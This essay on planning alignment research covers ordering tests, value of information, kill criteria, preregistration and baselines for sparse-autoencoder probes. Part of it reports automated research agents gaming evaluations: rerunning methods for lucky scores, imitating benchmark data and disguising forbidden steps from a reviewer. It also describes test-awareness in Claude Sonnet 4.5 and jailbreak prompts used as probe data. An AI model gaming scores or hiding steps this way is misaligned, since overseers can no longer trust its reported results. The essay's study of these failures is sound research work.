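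Sometimes only one of several attempts has to succeed. Korznikov and colleagues tried four sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs on their simpler artificial data, and the one that worked was enough to show that the method could recover the directions. For attempts like these, Ünlüyurt gives the rule of starting with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success, which favors cheap designs that are likely to work. A team could use the first rule to order an agenda's premises and this one to order the implementations it tries within a single test.

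A deadline can also change the plan. Agnetis and colleagues prove that, when every test takes the same time, the only reason to run tests side by side is to meet a deadline. In the debate example, running all three at once would always take 23 weeks of work but would give an answer after 12 weeks. A team that expects powerful AI soon might reasonably accept the extra work to get an answer sooner.

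### De-risking

The table of project lengths suggests that making failures show up early matters more than perfecting the order. Steinhardt calls this de-risking, which means finding a low-effort way to become confident about whether a task is feasible before trying to complete it. He would de-risk every component as far as possible before starting to build.

One of his examples is a project that requires training a model on a large dataset. Before spending a long time downloading and cleaning all the data, a researcher can download a few thousand examples, read some of them and compute a few statistics, which should reveal most of the reasons the dataset might be unsuitable.

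The three-week test of stable arguments could begin the same way, with the textbook theorems that Pfau suggested as debate topics. Before building anything, a researcher could spend an afternoon with twenty pairs of theorems, trying to write the honest side's case from independent pieces of evidence. If she fails on nearly all of them, the full test is unlikely to go well, but succeeding on most of them wouldn't show that an AI debater could do the same.

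Another of Steinhardt's techniques is to replace a component that is hard to build with a "cheating" version. A team interested in human judges could have people write the debates before training any debaters. He warns against cheating on the main source of uncertainty, because the prototype would then provide no evidence about it.

Testing a premise can also rule out more possibilities than testing one implementation. If a plan has three interacting steps and ten ways to do each, there are a thousand combinations to try. Showing that the idea behind one step can't work rules out all of them.

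Steinhardt guesses that sorting tasks by failure rate makes research two to three times more efficient, and that de-risking improves it much more. His evidence is his own experience. He made little progress for more than a year, then finished a project every four months on average after changing his approach, though he says other changes also helped.

### What a test is worth

It may be better to skip some tests than to plan on running all of them in order until one fails. The value of a test depends on how much its result would improve the team's decisions. Decision theorists call this the value of information.

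In an invented example, an agenda costs 100 and returns 200 if its core assumption is true and nothing otherwise. The team thinks there is a 40% chance that the assumption is true. Starting without a test would return 80 on average, which is less than the cost, so the team shouldn't do it.

Now add a test that the agenda passes 90% of the time if the assumption is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The chance of a pass is

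$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

and 0.36 of that comes from cases where the assumption is true. A pass therefore raises the probability to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. At that level the agenda returns 150 on average, a gain of 50. A fail lowers the probability to 0.04/0.52, or about 0.08, and the team drops the idea at no further cost. The team gains 50 with probability 0.48, so the test is worth up to 24.

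A perfect test would be worth 40, because it would let the team gain 100 in exactly the 40% of cases where the assumption is true. The team should therefore spend no more than 40 on any test. A less accurate test can still be the better choice. If the perfect test cost 25 and the imperfect one cost 5, the team would net 19 from the imperfect test and 15 from the perfect one.

A test isn't worth running, even for free, if no result would change what the team does next. Suppose the team is 80% sure of the assumption, and the agenda would pass the test 90% of the time if the assumption is true and 70% of the time if it is false. A pass raises the probability to 84% and a fail lowers it to 57%. The agenda is worth pursuing above 50%, so the team continues either way. Many benchmarks that researchers run on their own methods may have this problem, because an ordinary method would usually do well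 on them too.

A likelihood ratio makes such tests easy to spot. It is the probability of a result if the assumption is true, divided by the probability of the same result if it is false. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{result} \mid \text{true})}{\Pr(\text{result} \mid \text{false})}$$

For the useful test, a pass has a ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a fail has a ratio of 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. The worthless test has ratios of about 1.3 and 1/3. A team that is 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1, so only a result with a ratio below 1/4 can bring those odds under the break-even point.

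Two failures of the weaker test could together be enough, because they would lower the odds from 4 to 4/9, a probability of about 31%. This may be why the SAE team at Google DeepMind changed course only after other groups reported similar failures. But multiplying the effects of the two failures is valid only if the tests are independent, and two experiments with the same flaw may fail for the same reason.

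A failed experiment can have a ratio close to 1. A team that picked one of Korznikov and colleagues' four SAE designs at random would have had a 75% chance of failing on the simpler artificial data, even though the premise was true there. Even if the test always failed when the premise was false, a failure would have a ratio of 0.75, and a team that was 80% sure of the premise would still be 75% sure afterwards. Steinhardt similarly says that a failed experiment may rule out only 0.1% of the ways to implement an idea.

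### False kills, false passes and the threshold

The invented agenda breaks even at 50% because its two errors cost the same. A false pass wastes 100, and a false kill gives up a net gain of 100. Calling these losses $L_{\text{pass}}$ and $L_{\text{kill}}$, the team should continue when $p\,L_{\text{kill}}$ is greater than $(1-p)\,L_{\text{pass}}$, which means that $p$ has to be above

$$p^* = \frac{L_{\text{pass}}}{L_{\text{pass}} + L_{\text{kill}}}$$

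If nobody else is working on anything similar, success might be worth 500 instead of 200. A false kill then loses 400, and the threshold falls to 20%. The team is 40% sure, so it should start even without a test. The test is still worth running because a fail would lower the probability to 8%, below the threshold, and the test's value rises to 32.

The threshold rises if a false pass could lead someone to deploy a dangerous system. An additional expected loss of 300 brings the total loss from a false pass to 400 and raises the threshold to 80%. A pass on the same test leaves the team only 75% sure, which no longer meets the threshold.

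Factory inspectors face the same choice. *The Problem of Testing for the Fraction of Defectives* treats rejecting a reliable product as generally less serious than accepting an unreliable one. The reverse is probably true of an early research test, because a false pass usually leads to another few months of work and another test, while wrongly abandoning an idea may be permanent. Once people start relying on the method for safety, a false pass becomes the more serious error, so a result can justify further research while falling far short of justifying deployment.

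### What automated researchers do to the price

AI agents can now run many experiments on their own. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten alignment failures out of small open models. The failures included deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

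Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks. The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each benchmark and took the geometric mean of those fractions, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents could see each other's results. They weren't allowed to use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

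The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the humans.

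Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Scores for following instructions also fell on all ten failures, by as much as 12 points, but the check on general abilities used samples too small to reject drops of that size.

An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while Anthropic pays its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding GPUs, which is less than one day of one person's time. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier study in which agents working on weak-to-strong training recovered 97% of the performance gap after 800 agent-hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost of that work at about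 $18,000, or $22 an hour, including model training.

Computing is the largest expense in longer experiments. In *MatHarness* (2026), a system for automated materials research, the language models cost a few tens of dollars at most, while the simulations took hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours. Human time also remains an expense. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a ten-week project that needed one to two hours of human oversight a day while the agent was active, and does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a person.

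Someone also has to work out what the agents did. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about experiments at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, describes 16-hour runs that each produced a couple of hundred submissions in dense jargon. After one run, the researcher reported that everything had gone well, but a closer look showed that one agent had submitted more than ten near-copies of the same method so that random variation might give one of them a high score.

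Chen and colleagues saw the same behaviour, catching cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a better score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden step from the automated reviewer (some attempts did more than one). Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its failure. The count covers only the cheating that an AI monitor noticed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to hide it.

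Even honest repetition makes a pass less informative. In the invented example, a false assumption has a 20% chance of passing one test. If the agents try ten independent versions and report the best, the chance of at least one pass rises to 89%. The likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 4.5 to about 1.1, so a pass raises the probability that the assumption is true only from 40% to 43%, which isn't enough to start. The team can recover most of the information by retesting the best version once on fresh data, as Chen and colleagues did with their unseen benchmarks. But it won't realise that it needs to retest unless it knows how many versions the agents tried.

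Cheap attempts are most useful for keeping a team from wrongly rejecting a premise, because the team can try forty SAE designs instead of four before giving up. They help less when no benchmark captures the premise, because agents don't make human judges any cheaper. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating such research could produce convincing but wrong evidence of safety, even if the agents aren't attempting sabotage.

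### When the probabilities are guesses

The obvious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the probabilities. Steinhardt says his own are "completely made up", and he sorts tasks into rough buckets instead of estimating exact probabilities. His time estimates are better, with an average error of about 30%, and he thinks most people can improve theirs within a few weeks by logging predictions and results.

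A guess is good enough if any reasonable alternative would lead to the same decision. The way to find out is to change one number at a time. For the agenda that costs 100 and returns 200, with the 90% and 20% pass rates, the value of the test varies with the team's initial confidence like this:

| Initial probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
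| Value of the test | 0 | 2 | 13 | 24 | 35 | 26 | 17 | 8 | 0 |

If the test costs 10, it is worth running for any initial probability between about 27% and 78%. Two colleagues who put the probability at 30% and 70% should therefore agree to run the test, even though they disagree about whether to start the agenda.

The test's value is more sensitive to how often a false assumption would pass. With the initial probability back at 40%, raising that rate from 20% to 40% halves the value of the test to 12, and at 60% the test is worthless. Researchers might do better to estimate this rate than to argue, as they tend to, about how likely the assumption is to be true. They can often measure the rate, for example by running the test with the supposedly important ingredient removed.

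The order of tests needs the same check. In Steinhardt's example, raising the easy task's chance of success from 90% to 93% flips the order, but this hardly matters because the two orders differ by only six minutes. In the debate example, the test of stable arguments stays first unless its chance of failing drops from 50% to below 15%. Anyone who thinks the chance could be that low should spend the afternoon on the twenty theorem pairs before settling on an order.

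*Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) takes a more formal approach, studying how to order tests by their worst-case expected cost when the probabilities are uncertain. But Ünlüyurt notes that few papers apply any of this theory to real data, and a team with three or four tests can learn most of what it needs from a spreadsheet.

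## Writing the prediction and the stopping rule in advance

Once a team has chosen a premise to test, it has to say what result would count against the premise. This is much easier to do honestly before the data come in. Afterwards, the team can blame nearly any disappointing number on something like a small sample or a badly tuned model, sometimes correctly.

### From a premise about future systems to a prediction about today's models

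Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* is about how his team at Google DeepMind changed its approach after working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In it, he describes one way to get from a distant goal to an experiment. He starts with a theory of change and picks a goal that matters for future systems, such as making a model believe that nobody is testing it. He calls this goal a North Star. Then he looks for a proxy task that should track it.

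Anthropic had already done this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. The researchers recorded how the model's activations differed between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

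If the premise behind SAEs is true and an SAE has found the concept of harmful intent, a classifier built from a few SAE directions should respond to the intent itself. A linear probe on the raw activations may also pick up quirks of its training prompts, such as length or tone. The SAE classifier should therefore do better on kinds of prompt that neither has seen. Nanda's team predicted this, but the prediction was mostly wrong.

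Besides the premise, the prediction depends on the SAE having learned the concept well and on the new prompts being different enough that a probe relying on quirks would fail on them. A team should write these two assumptions down next to the prediction, because if the prediction fails, either one being false could explain it even if the premise is true.

Some premises are about systems that people can't supervise directly. Researchers can imitate this situation by handicapping themselves. For example, to practise interpreting a superhuman AI, they can agree not to read the model's outputs themselves and to show them only to a weaker model.

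Nanda's team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they had moved towards the North Star. Their early SAE work fails this test. They spent the first half of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active directions, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much from it. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody expected it or knew what reducing the error without eliminating it would allow people to do.

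A team setting a kill criterion also needs to ask whether failure would make it believe less in the premise, which can be untrue even when success would make it believe more. For example, if an SAE reveals a hidden goal that researchers trained into a model, that is impressive, but if it doesn't, the search may just have been poor, so the failure wouldn't give the team a reason to stop.

### How a proxy drifts from its target

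Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Selection alone is enough to cause this. Suppose each version of a method has a true quality $T$ and the proxy score is

$$P = T + E$$

where $E$ is everything else that affects the score, including luck and quirks of the benchmark. If $T$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, a version that scores $P$ above average has an expected true quality of

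$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,P$$

above average, where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the two parts. If these are equal, only half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The proxy still works in this case, since the winner really is better than average, but the gap between score and quality grows as the team tries more versions.

Drift gets worse when researchers redesign the method to raise the score. For example, a benchmark for lie detectors might use a lying model that always writes something like "I should lie now" in its reasoning. A detector that searches for those words gets a perfect score but misses any model that plans to deceive without saying so. Each redesign that raises the score on this benchmark makes the detector more specialised in finding such statements.

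Nanda's team recommends regularly testing one's own proxy by asking how it could diverge from the real goal and by trying the method on different data. These checks don't show when the proxy has stopped tracking the goal, so a team can also set aside a second measure at the start and use it rarely. If the proxy score keeps rising and the second score doesn't, the team is probably optimising for quirks of the proxy.

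A team should replace a proxy that has drifted. To avoid using the change to escape a bad result, the team can make it between tests, write and date a new prediction, and report how the method did on the old proxy.

### What goes into a kill criterion

A usable kill criterion specifies the measure, the method to compare against, the smallest difference that matters, the sample size, the date of the decision, what the team will do after each possible result, and who decides. Teams often skip the last two. Without them, the people who most want to continue will decide what the result means after seeing it.

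*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (Lu, 2026) is a good example from outside alignment. Lu tested whether ideas from physics could make language models smaller or cheaper to run, using an AI agent to do the computing. Before the tests, he wrote down his numerical predictions and the rules for shelving each idea, and saved them in a public repository that records the time of every change.

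One idea was that a model's attention to earlier tokens falls off exponentially with distance, so the model could ignore distant tokens. Lu's rule was to shelve the idea if ignoring them raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 5% or more. Perplexity rose by 96% in a pilot that used about eight minutes of computing.

A written rule doesn't catch mistakes in the data. Lu's second rule for the same idea was to shelve it if a different curve, a power law, described the attention better at the middle layer. He published that the power law fit better in 15 of 16 attention heads, the units that do the weighting. He later found that filler tokens had taken up 84% of the positions on average. Without them, the power law fit better in only four heads. Luckily, he also had the first rule, and the idea still failed by that one.

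Lu also wrote software to block any publication that lacked an earlier prediction on file, but found no evidence that it had ever been switched on. The public timestamps were the effective safeguard, because he couldn't change a prediction without leaving a trace. Of the 18 studies he has completed this way, 17 came out negative.

### How many examples the test needs

Suppose a linear probe classifies 80% of unfamiliar prompts correctly, and a team would care about SAE probes if they reached 85%. If each method gets its own set of prompts, the number needed per method is about

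$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. The usual 5% threshold for statistical significance gives $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$. The other term, $z_\beta = 0.84$, gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The calculation is

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.1275)}{0.0025} \approx 903$$

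or roughly 1,000 per method with some allowance for unusable prompts. Small differences are expensive. Telling 80% from 82.5% would take about 3,800.

Testing both probes on the same prompts is usually cheaper, because prompts that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. Let $\psi$ be the fraction of prompts that exactly one probe gets right, and $d$ the difference in accuracy. Then

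$$n = \frac{7.85\,(\psi - d^2)}{d^2}$$

If only the SAE probe is right on 10% of prompts and only the linear probe is right on 5%, $\psi$ is 0.15 and the team needs about 463 prompts. If the two probes' errors were unrelated, $\psi$ would be 0.29 and the team would again need 903 prompts, though it could use the same 903 for both probes. Two probes trained on the same examples will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the lower figure is more realistic.

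These formulas only cover variation between prompts. A thousand prompts from one source may be so similar that they provide only as much information as a few hundred independent ones, and a probe trained with a different random seed may score differently. More prompts of the same kind won't fix either problem, so the team should also use several sources and repeat the training with different seeds.

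### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no difference"

Suppose the team tests each probe on 200 separate prompts and gets 80% for the linear probe and 83% for the SAE probe. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out an advantage for SAE probes, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points worse to 11 points better. A test this small would miss a real advantage of 5 points about three times in four.

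An equivalence test handles this by starting from the assumption that the true difference is at least as large as a margin the team chose in advance, here 5 points in either direction. The team can reject this assumption only if the whole confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points. For the usual 5% error rate, statisticians use a 90% interval, because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at 5% each.

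A team deciding whether to drop SAE probes only needs to check whether the upper end of the interval is below 5 points. If it is, the team can stop, since it doesn't matter how much worse the probes are. With 1,000 shared prompts, disagreement on 15% of them and a measured advantage of 1 point, the 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 3.4. This result isn't significant either, but it rules out an advantage worth having, which the test with 200 prompts couldn't do.

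### Looking at the data more than once

Checking the score every day and stopping as soon as the answer looks clear makes a false positive more likely. If two methods are equally good, a single test at the 5% threshold will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If a team tests five times as the data accumulate and stops the first time the result crosses the threshold, it will be wrong about 14% of the time. With ten tests, it will be wrong about 19% of the time. The running average fluctuates, especially early on, and each test is another chance for a random fluctuation to cross the threshold.

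Searching through a model's training settings carries the same risk, so *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests stating the range of settings in advance.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of planned looks, so a 5% threshold becomes 1% at each of five looks. This is stricter than necessary, because successive looks share most of their data. A correction designed for accumulating data allows about 1.6% at each of five looks. Either way, the team has to fix the number of looks beforehand. It also has to count the looks it takes to check whether a method is failing, since stopping the first time the method falls behind makes the team more likely to abandon one that works.

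### A kill criterion written out

The invented example below shows how these pieces might fit together for the prediction about SAE probes. The Google DeepMind team did not use it.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction | SAE probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of harmful prompt more accurately than linear probes |
| Measure | Accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, from five sources that neither probe saw in training |
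| Comparison | A linear probe on the same activations, with the same training prompts and the same time for tuning |
| Smallest difference that matters | 5 percentage points |
| Sample size | 1,000 prompts, scored by both probes, and another 1,000 if the first batch is unclear |
| Looks | Two at most, each with a 97.5% confidence interval for the SAE probe's advantage |
| Interval entirely below 5 points | Stop work on SAE probes, even if the advantage is above zero |
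| Interval entirely above zero and reaching 5 points | Spend three months on SAE probes for detecting deception |
| Any other result | Run the second batch, and stop if that is unclear too |
| Date | Two weeks after the start, or three with the second batch |
| Who decides | A named researcher from another team |

The intervals are 97.5% because the team may analyze the data twice. If the probes disagree on 15% of prompts, the first batch leads to the right decision about 97% of the time, whether the true advantage is zero or 5 points. If their errors are unrelated, this falls to between 70% and 76%, but the second batch brings it above 90%. A true advantage of 3 points could lead to either decision, which seems acceptable because the team has already said it doesn't much care about an advantage of that size.

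The "stop" applies only to SAE probes. Nanda found SAEs "pretty great" at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, which this test wouldn't measure. A team that wanted to abandon SAEs altogether would also need to test how well they do that.

The plan should also be detailed enough for somebody else to run. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a prompt to ask a language model for the best first experiment to de-risk an alignment proposal. The answer must name exact models, data sources and metrics, so that a reader could implement the plan "to the letter".

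The plan can specify how to handle foreseeable problems. For instance, if both probes score 99%, the prompts are too easy to separate them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) describes this kind of problem, which arose after the researchers had registered their analysis. The models' answers often clustered at the top or bottom of the scale, so the planned statistical tests didn't suit the data and the researchers added others. They report that the direction of every effect stayed the same.

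Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes writing such adjustments into the plan, for example switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90%. For the probes, a safe version would be to decide this from the linear probe's score alone, before anyone has looked at the SAE probe's score.

### Does committing in advance change the results?

This practice is generally called preregistration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes it as posting the hypotheses, design and analysis on a public site with a timestamp, following the plan as closely as possible, and reporting any departures. It notes that people use the term both for plans that reviewers assess before the experiment and for plans that no one reviews beforehand. With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before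 anyone knows the results.

*An Excess of Positive Results*, a 2021 comparison by Scheel and colleagues, found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Less selective publication and fewer false positives are plausible reasons for the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, so the whole gap can't be attributed to committing to a prediction in advance.

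Preregistration may have less effect when the journal doesn't decide in advance whether to publish. Another comparison matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered, and found nearly the same share of positive results, 69% and 68%. It therefore doesn't show that preregistered studies report more null results, although Vaccaro cites it as evidence that they do. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 people against 116, and more of them had calculated the sample size they needed.

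Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large, US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which had been registered in advance, only two did.

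Twelve of those 25 later trials found a significant benefit on another outcome related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, almost half of the trials might have reported a success.

Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. The number of trials is small, and ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. They found some other explanations unlikely. For example, about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. They also counted a trial as null whenever its confidence interval included no effect, so some of these trials may have missed modest benefits.

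Machine-learning researchers have tried preregistration on a small scale. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) noted that NLP researchers rarely discussed preregistration, and argued for registered reports. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a workshop in 2020 in which reviewers judged proposals on their arguments and experimental design, without comparing numerical results, and a second workshop followed in 2021. The workshops show that reviewers can work this way, but not whether it makes machine-learning results more reliable.

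Still, there is good reason to think the problem exists. Vaccaro ran a simulation of anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number mentioned beforehand. She tested 2,430 combinations of model family, prompt, questions and a few other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked combinations from three model families and reported a consistent human-like bias, although most of the other combinations didn't support it.

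Vaccaro thinks preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, although some economists have argued that it is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anybody can rerun it. Her reason is that researchers can try many versions without anyone noticing. They could also do this before registering and register only the version that worked, so her template asks how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A dishonest researcher could lie about this, but hopeful researchers are the bigger danger in an early test of an agenda.

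A few AI-safety studies have been preregistered recently. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which tests how safety instructions affect groups of AI agents in 16 languages, registered three of its four studies. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical advice that omits important information, registered its hypotheses before its main data collection and published a table of every departure from the plan. In one important departure, the plan excluded empty replies, but the published analysis gave GPT-5.2's empty replies a harm score of 4. Without the plan, readers could not tell that under the original rule five of the six models would have met the first hypothesis and GPT-5.2 would have missed it.

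Studies like these seem to be uncommon. Both measure how current models behave, and neither has a rule for ending a research agenda. A written kill criterion for a major alignment agenda would be even rarer, unless teams are keeping theirs private.

### Time boxes

A kill criterion needs a prediction, and a team exploring a new phenomenon may not have one yet. Nanda's team time-boxes this stage by deciding in advance how long to explore. During that time, the researchers can follow their curiosity without worrying about proxy tasks. Every few days they stop to ask whether they have found anything interesting or are lost in details.

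At the end, they look for a proxy task that would show whether their insight is real and useful. They can choose the task after having the insight. It can be as simple as predicting what will happen if they change a particular part of the model, then changing it.

The team aims to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if it shows no sign of working. Nanda calls this target aggressive. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task can have one fixed-length extension. The team recommends discussing the decision with somebody outside the project, who has less reason to see promise in it.

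Two weeks won't suit every kind of research. Developing a new model architecture, for example, takes longer to give any feedback, so the team says the time box should be longer. The two-week review is less final than a kill criterion. Researchers who still have good ideas can go on, as long as they decide to rather than continuing by default. They can also spend the next two weeks on a different approach to the same problem.

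Under these rules, the six months the team spent improving SAE reconstruction would have included about a dozen reviews. Someone at one of those reviews would very likely have asked what the SAEs were for.

### Would such rules have stopped Newton?

When Nanda's team published its approach, one critic objected that this kind of planning steers people away from important science. He argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how a major breakthrough will change the world. He said Newton and Darwin couldn't have done it, especially before they had their theories, and would have done worse if they had only considered plans likely to work within ten years. He saw the approach as part of a wider pattern of AI safety researchers settling for small improvements and forgetting what it would mean to understand intelligence.

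Other commenters disagreed. One thought that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risks from AI. Another pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic is a more practical challenge to this approach, because it works differently and gets good results. His researchers pick a strange behaviour or an interesting question and try everything they can think of until they understand it. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. His team produced the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Nanda uses as a model of research with impact.

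Nanda's team concedes that the objection may be right, that its own members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work there should be, and that some part of the field should do it. But the team thinks this work is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it, so the next person to join should probably lean towards other work. It attributes Lindsey's success to unusually good judgement and a choice of important questions that few others were studying, and doesn't expect both from most researchers.

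The Newton example is a stronger objection to the deadlines than to the proxy tasks. Newton's theory made testable predictions, and a correct prediction from a hypothesis counts as a proxy task under the team's rules. But he would not have had one after two weeks, or even after a two-week extension, so a strict time box could end work like his.

Vaccaro argues that preregistration lets researchers explore as much as they like if they label it as exploration, and that a surprising result becomes more credible when a preregistered follow-up confirms it. The same division would work for a research agenda. People looking for a new idea could have long time boxes and no kill criterion. The team would write a kill criterion when it asks other people for several years of work based on that idea. Nobody seems to have compared research groups that use time boxes with groups that don't, so the two-week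 figure is based on one team's experience.

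## Comparing the method with the simplest alternative

The invented kill criterion compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with a linear probe given the same training prompts and tuning time. That row of the table matters as much as the sample size. Almost any method looks good compared with nothing, and a team can make its own method look good by putting little effort into the alternative. Comparing the method with a baseline, the simplest well-tuned method that could do the same job, guards against both problems.

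If an agenda's method is as big an advance as its supporters claim, it should already do something, however small, that a simpler method can't. A method that does no better than the simpler one today can still outperform it in five years, so a poor result doesn't prove that the agenda is hopeless. But its supporters then have to explain why an advance large enough to matter for future systems makes no visible difference on current ones.

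The comparison is useful even if the method loses, because the team can reuse the task to test later methods. Smith and colleagues point out that another group's experiment on using SAEs to make a model forget dangerous knowledge later became part of a benchmark for new SAE designs.

### What makes a comparison fair

The task should make sense to someone who has never heard of the method. Finding the harmful prompts is such a task, and people can try it with any method. "Reconstruct the activations from a few directions" is not, because a linear probe doesn't reconstruct anything and so can't be compared on it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach, applies the same standard to claims about what a model is thinking. Finding an SAE direction that affects the model and looks as if it represents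 awareness of being tested is weak evidence. It is better evidence if steering the model with a vector built from prompts about testing changes how often it resorts to blackmail.

A fair comparison also requires giving both methods the same data. This is difficult because SAEs are trained on huge amounts of unlabelled text, while probes are trained on a modest number of labelled examples. The usual compromise is to give both methods the same labelled examples for the final step and ignore the resources used to train the SAE, which favours the SAE.

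Equal tuning is probably the easiest condition to break by accident. Researchers may spend months on their own method and then run the baseline once with default settings. A simple check is to count how many settings they tried for each method.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built these conditions into a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They imagine a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on test data. The researchers then add SAE probes and repeat the procedure. The change in test score measures how much SAEs help that practitioner. If the researchers had chosen the probe by its test score, SAEs could have looked useful just because trying more probes gives more chances of a high score by luck.

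### Ceilings

A baseline sets the score to beat, but a team also needs to know how much better than that a method could do. It can measure this ceiling by giving one component an unfair advantage, such as the right answer, and leaving everything else unchanged. Burns and colleagues did this in their weak-to-strong experiments by training the strong model on correct labels.

Suppose that in a debate experiment only the debaters can read a passage, and a judge has to answer questions about it. The judge's score without debate is the baseline, and the score of a judge who has read the passage is the ceiling. If these are 70% and 74%, debate can raise the score by only about four points, so a small experiment that finds no improvement is weak evidence that debate doesn't help.

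A ceiling can also show which component is limiting a method. If the method still loses to the baseline when one component cheats, improving that component won't be enough to beat the baseline. If the cheating version wins easily, the component is worth more work. The conclusion applies only to the task the component cheated on, though, and one of the SAE experiments below shows how easy this is to forget.

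### Google DeepMind's test of SAEs

By early 2025, the team at Google DeepMind had put a lot of its effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without knowing how well they worked. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, shows which directions respond to a sentence the user enters. Smith and colleagues noticed that these directions often didn't fit a clear explanation.

The team wanted an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and that might favour SAEs. It chose detecting harmful intent in kinds of prompt not seen in training. It expected a probe limited to a few SAE directions to be less misled by accidental patterns on this task than a linear probe would be.

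The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks, which are text meant to bypass a model's safety training, and put some prompts inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a request without answering it. The team labeled a harmful request with a jailbreak as harmful, whether or not the model complied, and a request to count the words in a harmful request as harmless.

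The out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections and used two jailbreaks and two innocent tasks that weren't in the training set. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the out-of-distribution set had 3,850. The team ran the probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a larger model from the same family as the small Google model described earlier, and found that layer 20 worked best.

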